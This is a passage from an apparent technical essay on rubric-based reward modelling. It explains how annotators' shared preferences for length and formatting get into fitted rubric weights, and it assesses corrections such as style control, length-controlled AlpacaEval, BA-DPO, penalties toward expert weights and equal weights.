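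Some of the annotators' taste did get into the list. Of the 159 items about code, 118 concern format, such as whether the code sits in a properly marked block. *Support Vector Rubrics* explains that HelpSteer3's code preferences often depended more on presentation than on whether the program worked. On RubricBench, only 32 of the system's 45,693 selections were code items, so the test gives little idea of the harm they could do.

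Discovered items led to the wrong verdict in some cases and the right one in others. When one user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school, the system ranked four bullet points of advice above the rewritten text, because its items rewarded clear bullets and coherence and none covered whether the answer had done the task. When another user wanted a polite email, discovered items about sticking to the request correctly favoured a 244-character reply over a 482-character one full of extras, while the human-written items rewarded completeness and favoured the longer reply. Overall, the two sets of items led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs, so their mistakes are quite different even though their scores are similar.

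### Auto-Rubric under style control

Auto-Rubric, built by Xie and colleagues, needs far fewer labels. It used 70 HelpSteer3 pairs to produce about 60 items, grouped under five themes. A judge model uses the list to choose an answer, and the system fits no numerical weights.

Xie and colleagues used these choices to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared it with versions trained on other signals, including Skywork, a conventional reward model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent. Both also have a version that adjusts the win rate for surface features (style on Arena-Hard, length on AlpacaEval).

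| Source of training preferences | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

On Arena-Hard, the adjustment raised the Auto-Rubric model's win rate by 2.8 points and lowered the Skywork model's by 4.8. A model that won mainly through style should score lower after the adjustment, so this is a good sign for the rubric. The AlpacaEval result is less clear, since both models' scores fell and ended only 0.7 points apart.

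Xie and colleagues took all the comparison figures from another paper. Each of the seven Qwen models in those figures, including the one the team started from, lost at least 3.4 points on Arena-Hard when style control was applied. Only the team's own model gained points, which could partly be due to a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result from Auto-Rubric on RubricBench. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, it scored 56.8%, compared with 56.4% for the same judge without items. However, they used it to write new items for each prompt, so the result may not apply to the fixed list from 70 pairs.

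### Why these rubrics might resist surface bias

Synthetic negatives are useful but not essential. If a rejected answer looks as good as the preferred one and is worse only in substance, form can't explain the label. *Support Vector Rubrics* had only about 850 synthetic negatives in its pool, alongside nearly 35,000 ordinary pairs. Removing the synthetic negatives lowered its RubricBench score from 82.8% to 79.0%, still 20 points above the score with items that the judge wrote for itself. Liu and colleagues used no synthetic negatives, and their 8-billion-parameter system reached 81.1% with an untuned judge on the hardest tier of RM-Bench, where the best rival in their comparison scored 76.1%.

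How the items were found mattered more. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the score fell by 9.3 points when items came from asking what makes a good response instead of what separates the two answers. Giving the six selected items equal weights lowered it by 18.5 points, but this drop exaggerates the benefit of fitting, because usually only some of the six have a learned weight and the rest are there for variety. With one item per prompt, the system still scored 81.5%, so much of its success comes from picking a single decisive item.

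Auto-Rubric's wording probably explains some of its resistance to length bias. Its theme on presentation calls for headings or bullets that suit the task, but also for concise sentences, no filler and no excessive formatting, so a padded answer should score badly. Xie and colleagues credit this emphasis on clarity and conciseness for the result under style control, but they didn't train a model without that wording.

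The same theme also contributes most to agreement with the labels. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 for the theme on factual accuracy. Presentation therefore strongly influences Auto-Rubric's choices, and the wording mainly determines which kind of presentation it favors.

An item can also overcorrect. Given a request for an executive summary, Liu and colleagues' system wrote a rule against unrequested headers and bullet points. The rule correctly counted against a long answer that broke off mid-sentence, but it would also count against a complete summary with helpful headings.

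The quality of the labels is harder to assess. All three systems drew at least some of their pairs from HelpSteer3, and if its annotators mostly judged substance, the items will mostly measure substance. The code items show that the annotators didn't always do so. Xie and colleagues repeated their process with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 84.4% with these labels and 84.6% with the human ones. Since the source of the labels made so little difference, the language model writing the items may be supplying much of their content from its own standard for a good answer. That standard isn't enough by itself, since prompt-only items do poorly on RubricBench.

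More careful labelling can also leave a gap in the items. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors before at least three experts compared each remaining pair. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves fewer pairs in which one report is clearly less accurate. Items discovered from the labelled pairs may barely cover accuracy, and a developer might have to add an accuracy item by hand.

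## Why the labels cannot reveal their own bias

A developer who suspects that raters overvalue length or formatting will probably check the labels for it, usually by measuring held-out agreement and agreement between raters, and by keeping only unanimous pairs. These checks are good at catching carelessness, but they miss a bias that all the raters share, and such a bias can even improve their results.

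### Checks that use the same labels

Held-out agreement cannot reveal the labels' bias because the held-out labels come from the same raters as the labels used for fitting. In the earlier example with accuracy, thoroughness and length, held-out agreement was highest for the weights that identified the better answer least often.

A shared bias can raise agreement between raters. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. If length doesn't matter to the raters, each picks at random, and two raters agree 50% of the time. If every rater instead has a bias of 1 towards the longer answer, measured in log-odds (the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula compares totals), each picks the longer answer 73% of the time, and two raters agree 61% of the time. The labels look more reliable but still contain no information about quality.

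Keeping only unanimous pairs strengthens the bias toward longer answers. With four raters, the chance that all pick the longer answer is 0.731⁴, or 28.6%, and the chance that all pick the shorter one is 0.5%. The longer answer therefore wins 98% of unanimous pairs, compared with 73% of individual votes.

Requiring four independent raters to be unanimous multiplies the log-odds of a verdict by four, which scales up the effects of both quality and bias. If the shorter answer is better by 2 in log-odds, a bias of 1 towards length makes 27% of individual votes wrong but only 2% of unanimous verdicts. If the shorter answer is better by only 0.5, requiring unanimity raises the share of wrong verdicts from 62% to 88%. The requirement therefore reduces errors when the quality difference is larger than the bias and increases them when it is smaller. It leaves the ratio of bias to quality unchanged,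 so it doesn't correct a rubric's relative weights.

Agreement also depends on which answers the raters compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) measured agreement across six systems, several similar in quality, and found it was substantially higher with only three clearly different systems. High agreement can also be a sign of careful reading, though careful readers can still share a preference for headings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of answers, found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed.

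MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, shows how much unanimous judgments can hide. Two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judge each pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). They also vote separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026).

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha treats this figure as a minimum because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. A developer who had hired only one of the groups would have seen unanimous labels on all 2,885 pairs and no sign of the conflict.

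Asking a language model to check the labels may not help much either. All three judge models that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason, which Jha has not tested, is that developers train such models on crowdworkers' preferences. In that case, a judge model would not be a fully independent check on crowdworkers' labels.

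### What the votes determine

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) works out how much preference labels can reveal about the raters' biases. The method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The user names an attribute in advance, such as headings, and the method gives each rater a bias parameter for it.

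Write *r* for an answer's reward, which stands for its quality, and let *g* be 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Rater *k* has bias *θ*(*k*). The log-odds that this rater prefers A to B are

*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *θ*(*k*) × (*g*(A) − *g*(B))

and the logistic function turns them into a probability, as in Bradley–Terry.

Two raters, Anna and Ben, compare a pair in which only A has headings. Let *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B). Anna's log-odds of choosing A are *d* + *θ*(Anna), and Ben's are *d* + *θ*(Ben). With enough votes, a developer can estimate both sums. Subtracting Ben's from Anna's removes *d* and leaves *θ*(Anna) − *θ*(Ben), which is how much more Anna favours headings than Ben does.

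Suppose we add a constant *c* to the reward of every answer with headings and subtract *c* from both raters' biases. Anna's log-odds become (*d* + *c*) + (*θ*(Anna) − *c*), the same as before, and Ben's don't change. If both answers have headings, *c* cancels out of the difference in reward, and if neither has them, *c* never enters. Every vote is exactly as probable as before, so no number of votes can determine *c*.

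The biases can vary only in this way. If *d* changes on one pair, Anna's and Ben's biases must both change by the opposite amount to keep their log-odds the same. *d* must then change by the same amount as before on every other pair where only one answer has headings. Ferrara and colleagues prove this result for any number of raters, provided that a chain of pairs judged in common links them all.

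Suppose the two answers are equally good apart from the headings, and that Anna's log-odds are 0.6 and Ben's are 0. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of headings | Anna's bias | Ben's bias | Anna chooses A | Ben chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 64.6% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 64.6% | 50% |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 64.6% | 50% |

In the first row, headings are worth 0.3 and the raters' biases average zero. In the second, headings are worth nothing and the raters overvalue them by 0.3 on average. In the third, headings make the answer worse.

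The same ambiguity affects a rubric with an item for formatting. Ordinary fitting has no bias parameters, so it assigns the whole average preference of 0.3 to the item's weight. But "formatting is worth 0.3" and "every rater overvalues formatting by 0.3" predict every label equally well, including the held-out ones. Raters could also overvalue thoroughness in the same way, even though it isn't a surface feature. Choosing between the explanations requires deciding what formatting or thoroughness is worth to the reader, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision.

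Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate a person's behaviour into what the person wants and how the person acts on it, and show that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. A rater who always picks the longer answer may want long answers, or may want short ones and choose wrongly every time.

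Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the second explanation, because reversing both what a person wants and how they act on it takes hardly any extra description. A realistic account, which includes many particular human biases, is more complicated than the claim that people want exactly what they choose. This part of their argument is less rigorous because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

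Ferrara and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity by assuming that people choose mainly on quality, with an additive bias towards a named attribute. This leaves only one number undetermined, but the assumption doesn't come from the votes. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a correct model of people's irrationality can extract additional information from their mistakes, and that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. This is a good reason to model bias, but a developer still needs grounds for believing the model has the right form.

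### An experiment with planted biases

To test their method where the right answer was known, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 raters who voted based on both the answers' quality scores and the names. The raters' biases towards woman-coded and black-coded names each averaged about 1 in log-odds. Before preference training, the smaller of their two main models signed with each kind of name about equally often.

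Ordinary DPO raised that model's probability of choosing a woman-coded name from 0.50 to 0.96, and of choosing a black-coded name from 0.52 to 0.99. When DPO included one shared bias parameter for each attribute, the probabilities ended at 0.55 and 0.61. Across both attributes and both models, the adjusted method removed 81% to 95% of the shift ordinary DPO caused, with no loss of quality as measured by a separate reward model.

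A version with a parameter for each rater also estimated each rater's bias, and its estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases. Adding the same constant to every estimate would leave those correlations unchanged, so they confirm only the estimated differences between raters, which is the part of the biases that the votes determine.

The training setup determined the constant that the labels left undetermined. The bias parameters started at zero, and the model started as a copy of a reference model. The bias parameters also had a much higher learning rate than the model, so they absorbed most of the shared preference before the model did. As a result, the trained model used each kind of name about as often as the reference model did. In effect, the method assumes that the reference model's rates are correct.

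That assumption was correct here because the names added nothing to quality and the reference model was balanced. If the reference model had signed 80% of its answers with woman-coded names, the method would have tended to keep the share near 80%. The simulated raters also followed the same formula that the method fits, which real raters may not do.

The share of the shift removed also depends on the balance between the two learning rates. When Ferrara and colleagues quadrupled the model's learning rate in a version that trained only a small set of added parameters, that share fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded ones, even though the votes were the same.

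A developer can instead choose the rate directly. Ferrara and colleagues trained the biased DPO model further towards a rate of one half, without using any votes. Its probabilities fell to 0.50 for woman-coded names and 0.47 for black-coded names. A target of one half is easy to defend for names, but answer length has no comparable target.

### Length bias in MultiPref

Ferrara and colleagues then used length as the attribute, with the real votes in MultiPref, excluding ties. They called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. About 59% of the votes were on pairs with a long answer, and the long answer won 73% of those votes.

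DPO increased the average length of the smaller model's answers from 289 to 384 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The adjusted method removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

In a closely related set of runs, they also measured how well the smaller model's implied preferences predicted held-out votes:

| Training method | Pairs with one long answer | Other pairs |
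|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 64.0% | 52.1% |
| Adjusted for length bias | 52.6% | 51.6% |

Weighted by the number of votes of each kind, overall agreement is about 59% for ordinary DPO and 52% for the adjusted method. Almost all of ordinary DPO's advantage comes from pairs in which one answer was much longer. A developer who selected models by held-out agreement would therefore choose the one that had learned more of the raters' preference for longer answers.

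Ferrara and colleagues infer that the bias has left the model because the gap between the two columns has nearly disappeared. That is plausible, but an unbiased model might also predict votes better when answers differ in length, because one answer may contain much more useful material. Closing the gap could then remove some real quality along with the bias. The experiment shows that the method can undo about half of the lengthening, but it doesn't show whether that is the right amount.

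### Tests that bring in outside information

To separate bias from quality, a developer needs information that the votes don't contain. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased. If they are unbiased, their votes measure how much the attribute adds to quality, and the developer can then work out the other raters' bias. But it is hard to know that they are unbiased. Other tests use constructed answers, additional measurements or different groups of raters. Their results apply to the kinds of answers tested, and a model trained on the rubric may produce other kinds.

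One option is to show raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in a surface feature. In the planted data, votes on answers that were identical except for the name gave an estimated bias of 0.95 towards woman-coded names, close to the actual average of 1.00. Votes on all pairs with different gender-coded names gave an estimate of only 0.71, because differences in quality obscured the effect.

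Changing one feature of the text itself is harder than changing a signature. To test judge models, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) started from 500 human-labelled examples for each type of bias and tried to alter one feature while preserving quality. When testing biases other than length, it excluded examples with large differences in length. Human raters could judge pairs made the same way.

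Such a test measures how strongly raters respond to the feature, but that response is the sum of the feature's value and the raters' bias, so someone has to judge the value separately. This is easy for a name or for padding, and much harder for headings. Isolating a feature can also make it more noticeable. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this is one reason people preferred lists considerably more strongly in the study's rewritten pairs than in ordinary training data.

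A developer can also reverse which answer is longer, as Yang and colleagues did with legal work. This shows how much raters' choices depend on length in realistic answers. To test the rubric, the developer would score the original and reversed pairs with both fitted and equal weights. If the fitted totals switch to favoring the other answer when the raters do, but the equal-weight totals don't, the fit has probably absorbed some of the preference for length. Critics could still object that the longer version contains better analysis.

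Labelling projects commonly include answers of known quality, mostly to catch inattentive annotators. *Play Favorites* (2025) altered answers so that they deserved low scores on particular qualities, and removed annotators who repeatedly missed the problem. It also compared annotators' scores with those of a more expert team on 210 answers. An annotator could pass both checks and still overvalue length, especially if the expert team did too.

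A test for bias has to set the surface feature against quality. For example, raters could choose between a plain, correct answer about ibuprofen and a neatly formatted one with a dangerous error. If 60% of them choose the dangerous answer, their bias towards formatting seems to exceed the difference in quality by 0.41 in log-odds. That figure is only a lower limit on the bias, because the difference in quality on that scale is unknown.

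The raters may also have missed the error, which would be deficiency rather than contamination. A second group of raters could compare the correct answer with an unformatted version of the dangerous one. If they choose the dangerous answer as often as the first group did, formatting isn't the cause.

Adding a surface feature to the rubric and refitting it shows which weights had absorbed the effect of that feature. In the earlier example, adding length returned the weights on accuracy and thoroughness to their true values. Checking whether the rubric's totals correlate with length is less informative, because thorough answers tend to be longer and the correlation would be 0.24 even with the true weights.

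But the weights can also change when the raters have no bias. Suppose raters ignore length and follow the true weights, while the judge model's thoroughness scores contain random error with half the variance of the true scores. Fitting weights for accuracy and thoroughness alone gives thoroughness a weight of 0.19. Adding length to the fit lowers this to 0.16 and gives length a weight of 0.09, because length contains information about thoroughness that the noisy scores lack. A real quality missing from the rubric could have a similar effect if longer answers tended to have more of it.

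The MultiPref results suggest that the estimated length bias depends on how well the model measures quality. Before any adjustment for content, the longer answer had an advantage of 0.99 in log-odds. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a model and the bias parameters together, the estimated bias was 0.77 to 0.81 with the smaller model and 0.69 to 0.71 with the larger one. The larger model may have recognised more of the quality in the longer answers, so a better measure of quality could reduce the estimate further.

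Finally, a developer can fit separate weights for raters with different expertise. The votes determine how the groups differ, so this test can reveal, for example, that crowdworkers value formatting more than experts do, but not a bias that both groups share. A difference may also reflect different needs rather than bias, since experts might need headings less than ordinary readers do. As before, the developer should compare the ratios between weights, not their raw sizes.

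Comparing how the two groups rank AI models is a much weaker test. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers ranked all six models in the same order even though they disagreed on individual pairs. Jha estimates that with ten models covering the same range of win rates, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. Rubric weights are fitted to labels on individual pairs, so a stable ranking gives little reassurance about them.

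If the weight on layout falls relative to accuracy when raters have longer to read, some of the preference for layout probably came from haste. The developer should assign time limits at random, because raters who choose to spend longer may be facing harder pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that raters who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed more often, which suggests that extra reading can reflect indecision. A preference that remains when raters have unlimited time could still be a bias.

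Comparing raters also requires records of who cast each vote. EcomWriteBench's labels have no annotator identifiers, as Liang and colleagues note, so they can't show whether some of the retail workers cared more about polished prose than others. Jha ran into the same problem with HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, whose publishers released only combined scores. In PRISM, no two people rated the same conversation, so the dataset can't show how two raters would judge the same answers.

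## Correcting the weights

A developer who suspects that raters overvalue length has four main ways to keep that preference out of a rubric's weights. The developer can include length as an extra feature in the fit and then leave it out of the score, or add a penalty that keeps the weights near values chosen in advance. The developer can also skip fitting, or use a small set of more trustworthy judgments to correct a fit on many cheap labels. All four methods need something the labels don't contain, such as a view about what length is worth or which items matter most.

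### Fitting length, then dropping it

Adding length to the rubric in the earlier example corrected the weights on accuracy and thoroughness but made the total reward length directly. The developer can keep those two weights and discard the one on length. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the procedure is to estimate

log-odds of choosing A = *w* · (difference in item scores) + *γ* × (difference in length)

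and then score each answer with *w* alone. In the example, this leaves the true weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for thoroughness, so the rubric ranks the better answer higher in every pair, up from 89.7%. Held-out agreement falls by 3.4 points, so it is no guide to whether the correction worked.

The length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark made this method well known. AlpacaEval's win rates come from a GPT-4 judge, which compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with three terms:

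log-odds = model term + *φ* × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how the model would do if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

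To test the correction, they asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the request, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

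The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave more weight to length than Chatbot Arena's voters did. It isn't evidence that the corrected score is free of human bias, because the voters also tend to choose longer answers.

Chatbot Arena's operators applied the same idea to human votes and called it style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each enters the fit as

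(feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B)

rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before rescaling, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. In the new ranking, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The operators have since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and the style-controlled ranking has been its default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) gives a later set of coefficients. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest, using the same method in two rounds of voting on models that AI agents had trained.

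| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that if two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, voters choose the longer answer about 56% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer. The RSI Arena figures come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370.

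Small samples only partly explain why the coefficients vary so much. Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, which makes the effects of these features hard to separate. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had this problem even with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government chatbot arena. A one-standard-deviation difference in bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when they fitted it alone, by 19% when they included other formatting, and by 11% when they also included length and language features.

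If the developer drops both length and bold text from the rubric, it doesn't matter how the fit divides credit between them. The division between length and thoroughness does matter, because thoroughness stays in the score. In the example, length and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.6, so adding length to the fit means the developer needs about 65% more labels to estimate the thoroughness weight as precisely, assuming the same amount of noise. If the correlation were 0.9, the developer would need about nine times as many.

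### When length is worth something

Dropping length is correct only if length adds nothing to quality beyond what the items already measure. Suppose longer answers tend to include worked examples, which help readers but aren't covered by any item. Part of the 0.5 that annotators give to length is then real value, and the rest is bias. The labels are the same whatever the split, so the fit gives the same weights. The table compares the rubric that drops length with the original two-item fit, which ignored length and so overweighted thoroughness.

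| Real value of length (out of 0.5) | Better answer ranked higher, length fitted and dropped | Better answer ranked higher, no correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 0.3 | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 87.2% |

The correction does more harm than good once the real value of length exceeds about 0.22, or 45% of the weight that annotators give it. Such over-correction is hard to detect because, as Lamparth and colleagues prove, it can produce the same results as a successful correction on a fixed set of test answers, even when the evaluator knows each answer's true quality.

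Noisy item scores also cause over-correction. When the judge model misses some of a response's thoroughness, the fit attributes part of the effect of that thoroughness to length, and the developer then removes it when correcting for length.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, reports that users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait made the model seem more thoughtful. Controlling for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers from 2nd place to 7th. But such models are slow because they spend time working on the problem, and Scale AI found that this work helped on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time therefore probably also removed some of the benefit of reasoning.

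LMSYS acknowledges the same difficulty with length, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with external benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A rubric developer could do the same with raw and adjusted weights, then examine the pairs on which the two sets disagree.

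The value of length also depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a detailed briefing wants a longer answer than someone who asks for a yes or no, but a single length coefficient applies equally to both requests. Arena had a similar problem with answers based on web searches. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 it went back to plain Bradley–Terry for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

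Even for one kind of prompt, the effect of length may not be linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming it is, and fits a curve instead. A curve still can't separate the part of the effect that reflects quality from the part that is bias.

Truncating answers can also inflate the corrected win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about the same length. The short answers nearly always lost, the fit attributed those losses to length, and the corrected win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient, so that the fit attributes losses to the model's weakness before length, reduced it to 12.2%. A rubric that uses this correction needs a similar safeguard if its training pairs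 include answers that are short because they are incomplete.

### Biases that nobody has named

Style control removes the effects of only those features the developer has thought to measure, and LMArena has repeatedly had to add more. It added emoji and emotional tone after noticing that newer models were more expressive. Very positive answers had a small advantage (coefficient 0.029), while emoji had almost no effect.

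In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons between two models, and found two more biases in the votes. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a feature for each bias. Both were easy to define once someone had noticed them, but votes affected by an unnoticed bias look like any others.

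Zilinskas and colleagues found that vocabulary variety, which most style controls leave out, is a strong candidate for inclusion. An increase of one standard deviation raised an answer's odds of winning by 16.8%, more than bold text did in the same fit. It isn't obvious whether to drop this feature, because a varied vocabulary could be mere polish, or it could mean that the answer repeats itself less and covers more material.

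Ferrara and colleagues' bias-adjusted training method has the same limitation. Correcting for features that a developer can name takes little work. LMArena has released its leaderboard code, including the extension that handles style features. Replacing the model terms with item scores would let that code fit rubric weights.

### Pulling the weights towards a fixed target

A penalty can limit the effect of biases that nobody has named. The developer chooses target weights *w*₀, such as equal weights or weights set by experts, and the algorithm minimises

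average squared error + *λ* × (sum of squared differences between the weights and their targets)

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the result is the ordinary fit, and as *λ* grows the weights approach the targets. In the notation of the contamination formula, the solution is

*w* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (Σ*w*\* + *λw*₀ + Cov(*x*, *b*))

where *I* is the identity matrix. The bias still enters through its covariance with the items, but the matrix in front is now smaller. In the length example, the bias raises the weight on thoroughness by 0.330 without a penalty, and by 0.182 when *λ* is 0.7. The penalty weakens the influence of sound judgments in the same way, since the fit can't tell them apart from biased ones.

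Suppose experts consider accuracy three times as important as thoroughness, but the true ratio is two to one. On the same scale as the fitted weights, the experts' weights are 0.85 for accuracy and 0.28 for thoroughness.

| Penalty *λ* | Accuracy weight | Thoroughness weight | Agreement with labels | Better answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 86.8% | 92.9% |
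| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 85.5% | 96.8% |
| 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Expert weights only | 0.85 | 0.28 | 81.4% | 96.4% |

At first, the penalty lowers agreement only slightly. With *λ* at 0.7, agreement falls by 1.7 points and quality rises by 7.1. In this example, a mixture beats both the labels and the experts because they happen to be wrong in opposite directions. If the experts had rated thoroughness three times as important as accuracy, they would have shared the raters' error, and a strong enough penalty would have lowered the last column from 89.7% to 81.2%.

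Developers usually choose *λ* by cross-validation, taking the value that gives the best agreement with held-out labels. Here that value would be close to zero, since every increase in the penalty lowers agreement. The developer instead has to choose *λ* by deciding how far to trust the labels relative to the experts, or by checking against judgments other than the labels.

The choice of target matters just as much. In Liang and colleagues' fit for retail writing, the targets came from the same annotators as the labels, so any taste the annotators shared affected both the targets and the labels.

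The ordinary ridge penalty pulls every weight towards zero, which makes estimates more cautious when votes are few. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a ranking of coding agents based on people's votes on browser games, uses such a penalty and fixes *λ* at 0.001 instead of learning it from the votes. This kind of penalty does little about a shared bias, because it includes no information about which items matter more.

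The penalty's influence also must not shrink as labels are added. The formula above adds *λ* times the penalty to the average error, so the penalty's influence doesn't depend on the number of labels. Some software adds the penalty to the total error instead, as a Bayesian prior of fixed strength does. The penalty then has less influence as labels accumulate, and the weights gradually return to the contaminated ones.

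### Equal weights

If the penalty towards equal weights is strong enough, the developer is effectively using equal weights rather than fitting them. Dawes defended that option in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). Equal weights did better than the models of the judges on all five prediction tasks in the earlier table. For graduate students' grades, they also did better on new cases than weights fitted to the actual grades, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.57. Dawes argued that the psychologist's main job is to choose the right variables and know whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome.

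Equal weights work well if a higher score on each item indicates a better response and the items' scores have similar spreads. Similar spreads matter because an item whose scores vary more has more influence on the total. It also helps if the items are positively correlated. For example, a rubric might have ten items, five of which should have three times the weight of the others. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.3, the equal-weight total correlates at 0.98 with the correctly weighted one. If the items are uncorrelated, that correlation falls to 0.89.

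Equal weights are also most competitive when labels are scarce or noisy, because much of what a fit captures is then chance patterns. Dawes's comparisons concerned this kind of error. A shared bias strengthens the case for equal weights only if it is large enough. In the example, the annotators' taste for length has a weight of 0.5. If that weight were below 0.35, the fitted weights would identify the better answer more often than equal weights, which ignore that accuracy matters twice as much as thoroughness.

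Ignoring such differences can cause serious scoring errors when one item is essential. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, equal weights give a wrong answer about the capital of France a higher score than a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

Equal weights can also be biased. A developer who writes five items about presentation and one about accuracy has given presentation five-sixths of the weight without fitting anything. Merging items that overlap reduces this problem, but the developer still has to decide how many distinct items each quality should have.

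### Weights set by experts

Experts can give the essential items more weight. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. Physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations and gave each item between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the items it meets, divided by the maximum possible. Negative points let physicians penalise dangerous statements directly, which a fit restricted to non-negative weights can't do.

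Having experts assign the points keeps ordinary annotators' preferences out of the weights, and a physician may know that a warning matters more than a tidy layout. But the points are still judgments and can be wrong. A physician may overrate an item because medical training emphasizes it, or because forgetting it once caused trouble. Experts' stated priorities can also differ from what they reward when they see whole answers, and it isn't always clear which is the better guide.

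Expertise doesn't guarantee a useful score either. In JudgmentBench, rubrics written by legal experts separated the intended levels of quality far less reliably than lawyers' direct choices did, although those choices partly followed length. A developer can check a rubric's points by asking several experts to set them independently, but this won't reveal a mistake the whole profession shares.

### Weights from comparisons of importance

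*Not All Criteria Matter* uses a language model in place of the expert. Models are unreliable at assigning numerical weights to a whole list, so the model only picks which of two items matters more for a given prompt. It compares each pair twice, with the order of the items reversed the second time, and the items are treated as equally important if the two answers conflict.

The judgments go into a table of ratios. If the model prefers one item to another, the method records that it deserves *α* times the weight, where *α* is a fixed number. Suppose *α* is 3 and the prompt is the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. The model considers the main risk more important than when to call a doctor, and both more important than layout:

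| | Risk | Doctor | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main risk | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Says when to call a doctor | ⅓ | 1 | 3 |
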